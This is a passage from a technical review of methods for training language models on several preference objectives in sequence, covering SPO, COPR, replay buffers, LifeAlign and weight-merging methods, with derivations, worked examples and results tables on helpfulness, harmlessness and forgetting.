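$$\max_{\pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}[R_2(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_1) \le H_0, \quad \mathbb{E}[R_1(x,y)] \ge H_1$$

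The averages cover prompts from the training data and responses from $\pi_2$. Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for constrained problems, replace each limit with a term in the objective. The multiplier $\beta$ penalises distance from $\pi_1$, and $\alpha$ rewards keeping $R_1$ high:

$$\max_{\pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R_2(x,y) + \alpha R_1(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}\right]$$

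This is the penalised problem behind DPO, with $R_2 + \alpha R_1$ as the reward and $\pi_1$ as the reference policy, so its solution has the same form:

$$\pi_2^* \;\propto\; \pi_1\, e^{(R_2 + \alpha R_1)/\beta}$$

Solving for $R_2$ gives $\beta \log(\pi_2/\pi_1) - \alpha R_1$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The first stage supplies $R_1$, because $\pi_1$ is its DPO solution and therefore $R_1 = \beta \log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$, again up to a term for the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, the prompt terms cancel. What remains are two log-ratio differences for each pair, one for each stage:

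$$d_1 = \log\frac{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad d_2 = \log\frac{\pi_2(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_2(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

The second objective decides which response is $y_w$, so $d_1$ is negative when the first stage favoured the other one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\beta d_{2,i} - \alpha\beta d_{1,i}\big)$$

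The minus sign before $d_1$ helps protect the first objective because training raises the whole expression in brackets. When the objectives agree on a pair, subtracting $d_1$ makes the expression start lower, so the pair needs a larger change.

Collecting the logarithms shows that this is plain DPO with a different reference policy:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \;\propto\; \pi_1 \left(\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}$$

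The new reference amplifies the first stage's changes. If that stage made one response 100 times more likely relative to another, the reference for $\alpha = 0.1$ makes it 158 times more likely. A developer could run SPO with ordinary DPO code by replacing the reference log-probabilities with $(1+\alpha)\log\pi_1 - \alpha\log\pi_0$. When both stages use the same responses, the first stage has already computed the log-probabilities under $\pi_0$. A new dataset would need one extra pass through $\pi_0$.

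In the ideal case, the final model is $\pi_0\, e^{((1+\alpha)R_1 + R_2)/\beta}$. This is the result of plain sequential DPO with a reset reference, but with the weight on $R_1$ raised from 1 to $1+\alpha$. In the earlier example with reward gaps of +2 and −1, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the margin only from +1 to +1.2.

The derivation guarantees a minimum level for the earlier reward only if $\alpha$ is high enough to meet the threshold. Lou and colleagues fix $\alpha$ at 0.1 in their main experiments, so their training does not enforce that minimum. They also propose adjusting $\alpha$ during training to keep the earlier reward near a chosen value.

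### How the extra term changes the gradient

Each pair contributes to the gradient in proportion to

$$\sigma\big(\alpha\beta d_1 - \beta d_2\big)$$

At the start of the second stage, $\pi_2$ equals $\pi_1$ and $d_2$ is zero. Plain DPO then gives every pair a weight of 0.50. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, SPO gives these weights:

| Relation between the objectives | $d_1$ | Weight in plain DPO | Weight in SPO |
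|---|---|---|---|
| Same response preferred | +50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Different responses preferred | −50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

A log-ratio difference of 50 corresponds to a first-stage reward margin of 5. The conflicting pair still pushes the model towards the second objective, but less strongly. It also needs less training to reach a given loss. If plain DPO reaches that loss at a second-stage margin of 3, SPO reaches it at 2.5 for the conflicting pair and 3.5 for the agreeing one.

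### The cost of a larger α

Lou and colleagues tested several values of $\alpha$ on their 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They used their altered version of PKU-SafeRLHF, with its fixed refusal, and trained on helpfulness before harmlessness. Two scoring models from the earlier Safe RLHF project rated the responses. Higher scores are better in both rows, but the two scales are not comparable.

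| Score | α = 0 (plain DPO) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.42 | 6.53 | 6.82 | 6.93 | 7.05 | 7.13 |
| Harmlessness | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.22 | −0.74 | −1.42 |

Nearly 90% of the gain in helpfulness comes from raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.05. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 adds only 0.31 to helpfulness and lowers harmlessness by 2.60, so on this data there is little reason to go above 0.1.

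The jump at $\alpha = 0.05$ is much larger than the ideal formula would suggest, since the formula gives the first reward only 5% more weight. The fixed refusal may be responsible. The helpfulness stage used the same sentence as the rejected response in about 5,100 pairs, twice over, and could have made it extremely improbable. If $d_1$ for these pairs were −200, their starting weight in the harmlessness stage would be 0.27 with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 0.12 with $\alpha = 0.1$. SPO would then learn little from the artificial refusals, which are probably the data that harm helpfulness most. A histogram of $d_1$ would show whether this happened.

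### Refusals of safe questions

Lou and colleagues separately tested the 7B model for over-refusal. They trained it for two passes on the helpfulness labels, then five on the harmlessness labels. After each harmlessness pass, they asked the model 200 safe questions from AlpacaEval and identified refusals with keywords and a manual check.

| Refusals of safe questions (%) | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
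|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential DPO | 62.5 | 30.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 46.0 |
| SPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference is far too large to be sampling error, although a true refusal rate of up to about 1.5% could still produce zero refusals in 200 answers. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, so the test does not measure how SPO handles harmless questions that sound dangerous. The training data also made this failure more likely, because nearly a fifth of the harmlessness pairs taught the model to prefer one stock refusal.

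The original PKU-SafeRLHF labels provide a fairer test of SPO. Lou and colleagues trained on these labels for harmlessness first and helpfulness second. With GPT-4 as the judge, SPO beat plain sequential DPO on 76–77% of the harmlessness questions and 53–56% of the helpfulness questions. SPO therefore protected the earlier objective without obviously harming the later one.

### Four objectives in sequence

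With more than two stages, SPO gives every earlier objective its own bonus. If all the bonuses have the same $\alpha$, the expression for the third reward is

$$R_3 = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_3}{\pi_2} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1} - \alpha(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right]$$

up to a term for the prompt. The factor $(1-\alpha)$ avoids double counting, because the move from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ already contains a share $\alpha$ of the first reward. Each new stage adds another $\alpha$ to the weight of every earlier objective. After four stages with $\alpha = 0.1$, the ideal weights are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, with the oldest objective the heaviest.

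To test this with objectives that are easy to check, Lou and colleagues took 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and inserted four marker tokens. One marker belongs at the very start of a response, one somewhere in the first half, one somewhere in the second half, and one at the very end. In each stage, every chosen response contained that stage's marker, while the other three appeared in chosen and rejected responses with 10% probability. They trained the model for one pass over the data per marker, in the order of the columns below.

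| Responses containing the marker (%) | Start | First half | Second half | End | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential DPO | 10.7 | 1.3 | 0 | 99.7 | 0 |
| SPO | 98.0 | 77.7 | 64.7 | 83.3 | 50.3 |

SPO scored about 16 points lower than plain sequential DPO on the newest objective but retained much more of its performance on the other three. Half of SPO's responses satisfied all four objectives, compared with none from plain sequential DPO.

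These objectives do not conflict, since one response can contain every marker. In the ideal case, plain sequential DPO would have kept them all, so its failure must come from interference during training. SPO can counteract this even when the labels neither favour nor penalise old markers. If the 10% chance applied to each response separately, about 9% of the pairs in the last stage had the start marker only in the chosen response, and another 9% had it only in the rejected one. Plain DPO initially weights both groups equally. SPO gives more weight to pairs with the marker in the chosen response, so training continues to reinforce it.

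The advantage was smaller on real ratings. Lou and colleagues trained on four attributes from HelpSteer2, one after another. In training order, SPO's win rates against plain sequential DPO were 57.3% on helpfulness, 55.3% on correctness, 57.6% on coherence and 49.4% on verbosity. Helpfulness and correctness ratings are so similar in this dataset that the second stage would mostly have reinforced the first even without the constraint.

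All these experiments used Llama 2 models from 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters. Lou and colleagues list the lack of very large models as a limitation. The win rates also depend on GPT-4's unreliable judgements of helpfulness. The refusal and marker tests avoid that problem, but both used artificial data. Experiments with a current model, unaltered preferences and several seeds would provide stronger evidence.

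### A target distribution instead of a growing margin

SPO's extra term applies only to pairs in the current dataset. That was enough for PKU-SafeRLHF, where both objectives use the same responses. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness halves share almost no prompts. SPO would still adjust the weights of the harmlessness pairs, but its loss would not directly measure damage to answers on helpfulness prompts, such as a question about cooking.

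*COPR* (2024) introduces continual optimal policy regularisation, which keeps a small sample of old examples and measures the damage on those. It also replaces the DPO loss with one that has a finite target. The procedure for each new task is as follows:

1. Give each response a fixed reward according to its rank. With $J$ responses to a prompt, the one in position $j$ from the bottom gets $(2j-J-1)/J$, so the two responses in a pair get −0.5 and +0.5.
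2. Calculate a target distribution over these responses by tilting the previous model's probabilities towards the higher rewards.
3. Train the model to match the target, with an extra supervised term that makes the top-ranked response more likely.
4. At the same time, penalise the model if it moves further from the stored targets of earlier tasks.
5. At the end, add a random 5% of the task's examples to the store.

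If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of ranked responses to a prompt and $A(y)$ is the reward from step 1, the target for task $t$ is

$$P_t^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{A(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} \pi_{t-1}(y' \mid x)\, e^{A(y')/\beta}}$$

The target is easy to compute because the sum covers only a handful of known responses. In the first worked example, the chosen response has a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one has −18, so the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are −2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, the reward gap of 1 adds 2 to the log-odds. This brings them to 0, so the target is 50% for each response.

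Once the model matches this target, the fitting loss is zero, whereas DPO would continue to widen the gap. *COPR* argues that this makes DPO prone to overfitting when it trains repeatedly on a few stored pairs.

The store holds prompts and their ranked responses. A developer can save the targets with them, because they are fixed numbers, and delete the old models. At the start of a new task, COPR measures the average KL divergence between the current model and the targets for each earlier task $i$. This value, $d_i$, becomes the limit. During training, the penalty weight $\lambda_i$ follows the rule

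$$\ln\lambda_i \;\leftarrow\; \ln\lambda_i + a\,\lambda_i\,(D_i - d_i)$$

where $D_i$ is the current divergence and $a$ is a small step size. The penalty grows while the model is beyond the limit and shrinks when it is back within it, whereas SPO normally keeps $\alpha$ fixed. But COPR resets the limit for every task. If the model drifted during the second task, the third task protects only what was left.

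### COPR's results

The main test trained Llama-7B on three tasks in turn: answering questions from HH-RLHF, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. A separate automatic scorer rated the outputs for each task from 0 to 1. The comparison included DPO with the same 5% of old data, and a model retrained with reinforcement learning on all the data so far.

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Average | Backward transfer |
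|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with stored examples | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.860 | 0.783 | 0.679 | 0.774 | −0.029 |
| Full retraining | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | – |

COPR had a better average than DPO but slightly worse backward transfer, so it learned the tasks better to begin with and did not forget less. Subtracting backward transfer from the final scores gives the average for the first two tasks right after their own stages, which was about 0.851 with COPR and 0.826 with DPO. By the end, COPR's lead on those tasks had shrunk from 0.025 to 0.020.

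The ablations show how much each part of the method contributed to the average score:

| Version of COPR | Average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.774 | −0.029 |
| Penalty weight fixed at 1 | 0.761 | −0.031 |
| No penalty on old tasks | 0.700 | −0.054 |
| No supervised term | 0.773 | −0.022 |

A fixed penalty on old examples recovers about four-fifths of what the model loses without any penalty, and the adaptive weight adds the rest. Storing 10% of the old data instead of 1% raised the average only modestly, from 0.764 to 0.784, but improved backward transfer from −0.041 to −0.019.

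A separate preprint with the same short title, *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024), describes a simpler version that stores 1% of old examples and has no adaptive penalty. On the same three kinds of task, its backward transfer was +0.006 with rewards set by rank and −0.021 with rewards drawn from a bell curve, compared with −0.026 for DPO with stored examples. The scores in the two preprints are not comparable, since DPO with stored examples averages 0.848 in one and 0.758 in the other. It is therefore unclear whether COPR reduces forgetting, as opposed to improving the initial learning.

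Neither set of results covers a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Both treat HH-RLHF as a single task, and the other two tasks are of different kinds, so a model can in principle do all three well. A harder test of COPR would train on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF in separate stages and count refusals and over-refusals after each.

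## Replaying earlier preference data

COPR uses stored examples to penalise drift. Replay is a simpler remedy that shuffles stored preference pairs into each new dataset and trains on the combined data.

### Between sequential and mixed training

If the developer stores no earlier preference pairs, replay is plain sequential training. If the developer stores every pair and keeps the original model as the reference policy, the last stage trains on all the data and has the same ideal optimum as mixed training. Practical buffers store only some of the earlier pairs, so they fall between these two cases.

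Suppose four datasets of 9,000 pairs arrive one at a time and the buffer holds up to 3,000 pairs. After each stage, the developer adds a random 20% of the new dataset (1,800 pairs) and deletes the oldest pairs if the buffer is full. Each stage makes one pass over the new data and the whole buffer. The last column of the table shows an alternative rule that always divides the buffer equally among the earlier datasets.

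| Stage | Pairs from the first dataset, oldest deleted first | Pairs from the first dataset, equal division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 (100%) | 9,000 (100%) |
| 2 | 1,800 (17%) | 3,000 (25%) |
| 3 | 1,200 (10%) | 1,500 (12.5%) |
| 4 | 0 | 1,000 (8%) |

Deleting the oldest pairs removes the first dataset entirely before the fourth stage, so from then on the loss includes no pairs that would keep the model from forgetting it. Equal division avoids this and processes only slightly more pairs over the four stages, 45,000 compared with 43,800 when the oldest are deleted. Plain sequential training processes 36,000 pairs, and retraining on the growing pool processes 90,000.

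The effect of replay depends on the reference policy. A stored pair might have a margin of 1.2 after its own stage. If the developer resets the reference, the pair starts the next stage with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, just like a new pair. In the ideal case, each replay adds the old reward again, so three replays leave the model with four times the original reward on that pair. Keeping the original reference is closer to what a developer wants from replay, because the pair starts at 1.2 with a weight of 0.23, and its weight rises only if the model begins to forget it.

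### LifeAlign's buffer and loss

LifeAlign, the method that Li and colleagues tested on their six-task benchmark, combines replay with a modified loss and an edit to the weights after each stage. Following the first rule above, its buffer adds a random 20% of each new task and drops its oldest pairs when full. Li and colleagues do not state the buffer's size, but their ordinary replay baseline stores 3,000 examples and draws 20% of each new stage's training data from them.

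The loss multiplies the DPO loss by a gate that shrinks as the model learns a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FPO}} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2 \log \sigma(m)$$

In focalized preference optimization (FPO), the gate is 0.25 when the reward margin $m$ is zero, because $\sigma(m)$ is 0.5. According to the paper, the gate stays close to 1 when the margin is zero or negative, which makes the loss nearly identical to DPO's, but this is not true near zero.

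The gradient does not shrink by quite as much, because the gate also depends on the margin and contributes a term of its own. Differentiating both losses gives the ratio of the FPO gradient to the DPO gradient:

$$(1-\sigma)^2 - 2\sigma(1-\sigma)\log\sigma$$

| Margin | Gate | FPO gradient as a share of DPO's |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.78 | 122% |
| −1 | 0.53 | 105% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 20% |
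| 2 | 0.01 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.7% |

New pairs therefore start with about 60% of their DPO gradient, while pairs with clearly negative margins get slightly more. The relative weights matter more than a uniform reduction would, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient. A pair with a margin of 0 has 61 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2 under FPO, compared with about 4 times under DPO.

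This protects old preferences only if old pairs have large margins, which again depends on the reference model. Li and colleagues measure the margin against an "unadapted" reference model, which suggests they use the original one. If the reference were reset at each stage, the gate would at first treat stored and new pairs alike.

Noisy labels are a further problem. Under DPO, a mislabelled pair that stays at a margin of −1 has 6 times the weight of a learned pair at a margin of 2. Under FPO, it has about 158 times the weight. Two of the six tasks come from HH-RLHF, whose labels are known to be unreliable.

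### Filtering and projecting each update

After training on a task, LifeAlign edits the change in the LoRA adapter before making it permanent:

1. Split each matrix of changes into independent directions with a singular value decomposition, which also gives the strength of each direction. Keep the fewest directions that account for 90% of the total squared strength. With strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first two account for 94%, so the other two go.
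2. Flatten the result into a long vector and find the part that lies in the space spanned by the updates from earlier tasks. Multiply that part by $\lambda = 0.5$ and leave the rest alone.
3. Add the edited update to the weights from before the task, and store it for use in later projections.

In two dimensions, suppose the earlier update points in the positive horizontal direction. A new update of (−3, 4) becomes (−1.5, 4), which halves the movement against the earlier task. But an update of (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 4), which halves movement that would have reinforced that task. Li and colleagues describe the overlapping part as conflicting with earlier knowledge, but the projection halves it whether it opposes or reinforces the earlier update.

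Liang and colleagues found a positive cosine of about 0.4 between the helpfulness and harmlessness directions in weight space on PKU-SafeRLHF. Step 2 would therefore shorten the second update by about 6%, all of it from the direction the two objectives share. If the updates were nearly orthogonal, the step would change almost nothing.

Li and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best. They explain that lower values preserve too little prior knowledge and higher values restrict new learning too much. In their formula, however, a higher value restricts the new update less, and $\lambda = 1$ leaves it unrestricted. They chose both settings using scores from their own experiments, which may slightly inflate the final results.

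### Results on six tasks

The table shows backward transfer for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the main experiment, on each of the three scores.

| Method | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | −19.06 | −11.82 | −9.21 | −13.36 |
| Ordinary replay | −6.29 | −0.42 | −6.66 | −4.46 |
| LifeAlign | +0.02 | +1.39 | +1.31 | +0.91 |

On average, ordinary replay removed two-thirds of the forgetting, but it removed only 28% on the judge's score. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure word overlap, so replay seems to have restored the wording and format of old answers much more than their quality. LifeAlign did well on all three metrics.

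Overlap scores can also fail to detect forgetting. O-LoRA, a baseline that keeps each task's adapter orthogonal to earlier ones, had a backward transfer of −1.93 when scored with ROUGE-L but −18.28 when scored by the judge.

LifeAlign avoided forgetting while learning the tasks slightly better on average than ordinary replay did. Its final average was 37.67, about the same as joint training, compared with 32.22 for replay. Subtracting backward transfer from these final averages gives the average score right after each task's own stage, which was 36.9 for LifeAlign and 35.9 for replay. L2P, a baseline that learns small prompts for the tasks, also had positive backward transfer (+1.85), but its final average was only 18.81, so it had learned little that it could forget.

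These scores are less informative about safety. Under the judge's instructions for the harmlessness task, a plain refusal of a harmful request scores 8 out of 10, while complying with a harmful request or refusing a safe one scores 1. LifeAlign averaged 54% on that task, which suggests that a large share of its answers made one of these two mistakes.

The ablation removed the new loss and the weight edits in turn:

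| Version | Backward transfer | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4.98 | 31.63 |
| New loss only | −2.49 | 34.50 |
| Weight edits only | −0.41 | 36.21 |
| Both | +0.91 | 37.66 |

The weight edits helped more than the loss. Their large effect is surprising, because the filter removes at most 10% of an update's squared length and the projection removes little unless the tasks overlap a lot. The version with neither part scored almost the same as ordinary replay, so it evidently still used the buffer. The other parts were never tested without replay.

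LifeAlign's advantage was much smaller on other base models:

| Base model | Replay: backward transfer | LifeAlign: backward transfer | Replay: final average | LifeAlign: final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | −4.46 | +0.91 | 32.22 | 37.67 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | −2.35 | −0.36 | 38.71 | 40.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.64 | +1.86 | 38.06 | 39.91 |

On Llama, the published ROUGE-L averages don't match the individual task scores, and correcting them reduces LifeAlign's lead from 1.9 to 1.5 points. Ordinary replay therefore nearly matched LifeAlign on two of the three models. A developer would have to decide whether a point or two justifies the added complexity, and without repeated runs it is hard to say how much of that lead is due to chance.

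Li and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on the tasks in reverse and in a random order (3, 1, 6, 4, 2, 5). LifeAlign beat ordinary replay in all three orders, and its backward transfer was always positive or close to zero. In reverse order, its backward transfer on the judge's score was +0.51, while replay's improved to −3.41 from −6.66 in the original order. Replay's improvement fits the idea that TruthfulQA's one-sentence answers cause much of the damage when they come last, because the reverse order puts TruthfulQA first, but it also moves all the other tasks.

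### How much replay is enough

The best recent evidence on replay buffer size comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight tasks with 5,000 examples each and varied the amount of replay. They compared replaying the original answers with replaying answers the model had written just before the new stage, keeping only the model's answers that scored best on the task's metric. All figures are averages over three seeds.

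| Replay budget | Original answers: accuracy (%) | Original answers: backward transfer | Model's own answers: accuracy (%) | Model's own answers: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | −13.9 | – | – |
| 1% | 62.6 | −4.3 | 65.5 | −2.3 |
| 2% | 63.7 | −3.9 | 65.6 | −1.7 |
| 5% | 64.5 | −3.5 | 65.8 | −1.4 |
| 10% | 66.1 | −1.4 | 65.9 | −0.7 |

Replaying 1% of the original data, or 50 examples per earlier task, removed about 70% of the forgetting. When little data was replayed, the model's own answers worked better than the original ones, but only if they were filtered. When 10% was replayed, the model's low-scoring answers gave a backward transfer of −3.5, which was worse than with the original answers.

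Small buffers were also enough to limit forgetting in *Neural Succession* (2026), a general study of continual learning. Across 20 task changes, meeting the study's 10% forgetting criterion took a median of 100 buffered examples and never more than 325. The study found no single buffer size that suited every task change. The first few examples helped most where forgetting without replay was worst.

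The choice of replayed examples matters as well as their number. In continued pretraining, *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that a 10% share of old data preserved much of a model's knowledge, and that covering a wider range of facts reduced forgetting further without increasing that share. This suggests that, for preference data, a buffer with many kinds of request would work better than one with many similar pairs.

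When the training budget is fixed, replayed examples displace new ones. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), the replay method with the least forgetting lost 3.5% of previously correct answers on held-out tasks, compared with 5.0% for random replay, but it gained only 0.49 points on the new task, half as much as random replay.

A developer could instead adjust the share of replayed data during training. *Replay on Demand* (2026) does this for continued pretraining by measuring how far the loss on old data has risen above the original model's. A DPO version could track the margins of stored pairs against a fixed reference and replay more when those margins fall. It would detect only forgetting that affects the stored pairs.

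None of these studies varies the amount of replayed preference data under DPO. The closest evidence is COPR's comparison of 1% and 10% stores, where the larger store halved the forgetting. DPO may need less replay than supervised training. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in general abilities after training on legal and medical data. Under matched conditions, the average loss was 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with supervised fine-tuning. A developer could start with a few per cent, check generated answers on the old objective, and increase the share if the answers get worse.

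### Storage, privacy and outdated labels

Storing preference pairs is rarely a problem. If each pair is 2,000 tokens long, at about four bytes per token, 3,000 pairs take up 24 megabytes. LifeAlign's record of past weight updates is probably larger than its text buffer, since an adapter the size of Bhandari and colleagues' would take up about 168 megabytes per task at two bytes per weight.

Privacy is harder to deal with, because preference prompts often come from real conversations and replay requires a developer to keep them long after the stage that first used them. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, describes the privacy of stored samples as an unresolved concern. Li and colleagues propose a version of LifeAlign without stored data as future work. Replay also adds to the risk of memorisation, because it repeats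 training on the same pairs. With three passes per stage, a pair that stays in the buffer for two more stages gets nine passes instead of three.

One alternative is to have the model generate its own replay data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) did this with a tiny model that learned four tasks on three-digit numbers, such as addition and sorting, one after another. This eliminated forgetting without storing any examples. Preference data is harder to generate because each prompt needs two responses that differ in the right way. This can go wrong, as it did when Razin and colleagues' model refused less often after training on pairs it had written itself.

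A developer can also build substitute pairs from public data. *Thomson* (2026) describes a "Rehearsal DPO" dataset meant to restore abilities that earlier training had weakened, including mathematics, safety and instruction-following. The prompts come from public datasets. Several open models answer each one, and a judge model from a different family ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs. This works even when the original preference data is unavailable, but the new pairs may not teach the same preferences.

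General data is a less reliable substitute for earlier preference data. Thede and colleagues compared legal training mixtures with and without general data, using both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Adding general data reduced forgetting for some abilities and models but increased it for others, particularly in default behaviour and in following instructions and formats.

Replaying even the original pairs can do harm if the developer's standards change. Suppose an old safety dataset ranks refusals above any answer about medication doses, but newer guidelines allow careful answers. Replaying the old pairs would then train the model to refuse questions that the new guidelines allow it to answer. The survey distinguishes such conflicts from forgetting and notes that most current methods address only forgetting. LifeAlign's loss could make the conflict worse, because an old pair that contradicts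 the new data gets a low margin and therefore a high weight.

Deleting the oldest pairs first is a poor solution because an old preference can still be valid. It would be safer to record which policy each stored pair reflects and to relabel or remove the affected pairs whenever that policy changes.

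## Merging models trained on separate datasets

A developer can also train a separate model on each dataset and then merge the models by combining their weights into one model. Each model is trained on only one objective, so later training can't weaken the results of earlier training, but the models may have changed the same weights in incompatible ways.

### Adding weight changes

The basic procedure has four steps:

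1. Make one copy of the starting model $\theta_0$ for each dataset.
2. Run DPO on each copy with its own dataset, using $\theta_0$ as the reference policy.
3. Subtract the starting weights from each trained copy to get its weight change, $\Delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$.
4. Add a weighted sum of the changes to the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i \Delta_i$$

An invented model with three weights shows what can happen:

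| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Change from helpfulness training | +0.04 | +0.03 | 0 |
| Change from harmlessness training | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Sum of the changes | +0.06 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Average of the changes | +0.03 | 0 | +0.03 |

Training moved weight 1 in the same direction in both models, so the sum of the two changes moves it further than either did alone. The changes to weight 2 cancel, so the merged model loses whatever they did for each objective. Only harmlessness training moved weight 3. The sum keeps that change in full, while the average halves it, and an average over five models would keep only a fifth of it.

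The ideal formula for DPO suggests what a merged model should do. Suppose that weight changes altered every log-probability in proportion to their size, which is roughly true for very small changes. Merging two ideal DPO models would then give

$$\pi_{\text{merged}} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{(w_1R_1 + w_2R_2)/\beta}$$

Setting both coefficients to 1 gives the end point of sequential training with a reset reference, and setting both to ½ gives the average of the two rewards. For the earlier pair with reward gaps of +2 and −1, the sum gives a margin of +1 and the average gives a margin of +0.5, compared with +0.30 for an equal data mixture.

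### Why DPO changes may interfere little

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) uses the same linear approximation to explain why DPO models might merge well. The DPO gradient for a preference pair is the difference between the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses. Where the responses share words, the two gradients largely cancel, so each pair should affect relatively few weights. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, over 90% of the entries in a typical DPO gradient were near zero, compared with 4–20% for supervised fine-tuning.

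In tests on GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model, merging the helpfulness and harmlessness models for HH-RLHF lowered performance on the two objectives by 0.027 and 0.026 with DPO, and by 0.110 and 0.102 with supervised fine-tuning.

The paper's headline 11- to 35-fold reduction in interference is harder to interpret because the measure depends on gradient size, and DPO gradients include the factor $\beta$ while supervised ones don't. With $\beta = 0.1$, that alone would make DPO's measured interference ten times smaller. A comparison that ignores gradient size still favours DPO. The most active 1% of weights for helpfulness and for harmlessness overlapped by 11–19% with DPO and by 49–55% with supervised fine-tuning.

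Sasaki and Sato note that the cancellation fails when the two responses have nothing in common. A refusal and a harmful answer have almost nothing in common, so safety data may benefit less than the theory suggests.

### Averaging, pruning and singular values

Merging methods differ mainly in how they treat weight changes that overlap or conflict. Weight averaging treats them like any other changes. Rewarded Soup is weight averaging with adjustable coefficients that add up to 1, and Task Arithmetic adds the models' weight changes with a scaling factor instead of averaging them. Model Stock uses the geometry of the trained models to set how far the average moves from the starting model.

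Pruning methods remove some of each model's weight changes before adding the rest together, on the assumption that many are unnecessary. TIES keeps the largest changes, and where models change a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest, which leaves the expected sum the same but makes the result depend on the random seed. DELLA also drops changes at random but is more likely to keep large ones. Breadcrumbs removes the smallest changes and the very largest, which it treats as outliers. Developers can combine DARE, DELLA or Breadcrumbs with TIES's rule for opposite directions.

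Treating each weight separately ignores how the weights in a matrix work together. TSVM instead applies a singular value decomposition to each layer's change, as LifeAlign does to its updates. TSVM then keeps the strongest directions from each model, makes those from different models perpendicular, and adds them up.

### Twelve merging methods and three data mixtures

Yang and colleagues compared twelve existing merging methods against their three data mixtures. They trained one model on each of their five groups of preference data, merged the five models, and scored the result on the same benchmarks. They also introduced a new merging method, RESM, which builds on TSVM.

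The table uses the same measure of overall gain as the comparison of mixed and sequential training. The middle column shows the Llama gain without OR-Bench, the over-refusal test that dominated that comparison.

| Method | Llama-3-8B (%) | Llama-3-8B without OR-Bench (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | 10.16 | 2.4 | 1.53 |
| Weight averaging | 7.39 | 3.3 | 0.04 |
| Rewarded Soup | 9.60 | 3.1 | −0.16 |
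| Task Arithmetic | 2.83 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| Model Stock | 1.68 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| TIES | 0.49 | −0.2 | 0.99 |
| DARE | 6.16 | 2.9 | 0.56 |
| DARE with TIES | 5.10 | 2.4 | 1.58 |
| DELLA | 10.95 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| DELLA with TIES | 11.10 | −1.3 | 0.69 |
| Breadcrumbs | 9.24 | 4.2 | −0.26 |
| Breadcrumbs with TIES | 10.15 | 1.2 | 1.54 |
| TSVM | 13.00 | 1.3 | 2.45 |
| RESM | 14.97 | 2.9 | 3.36 |

RESM has the highest published gain on both models, but nine of the twelve existing methods scored below the best mixture on each. Correcting the mixture's averages on Llama, as in the earlier comparison, lowers the mixture's gain to 8.8%, which six of the twelve methods exceed. Plain averaging still scores below the mixture, and on both models it scored below even the best of the five models it combined.

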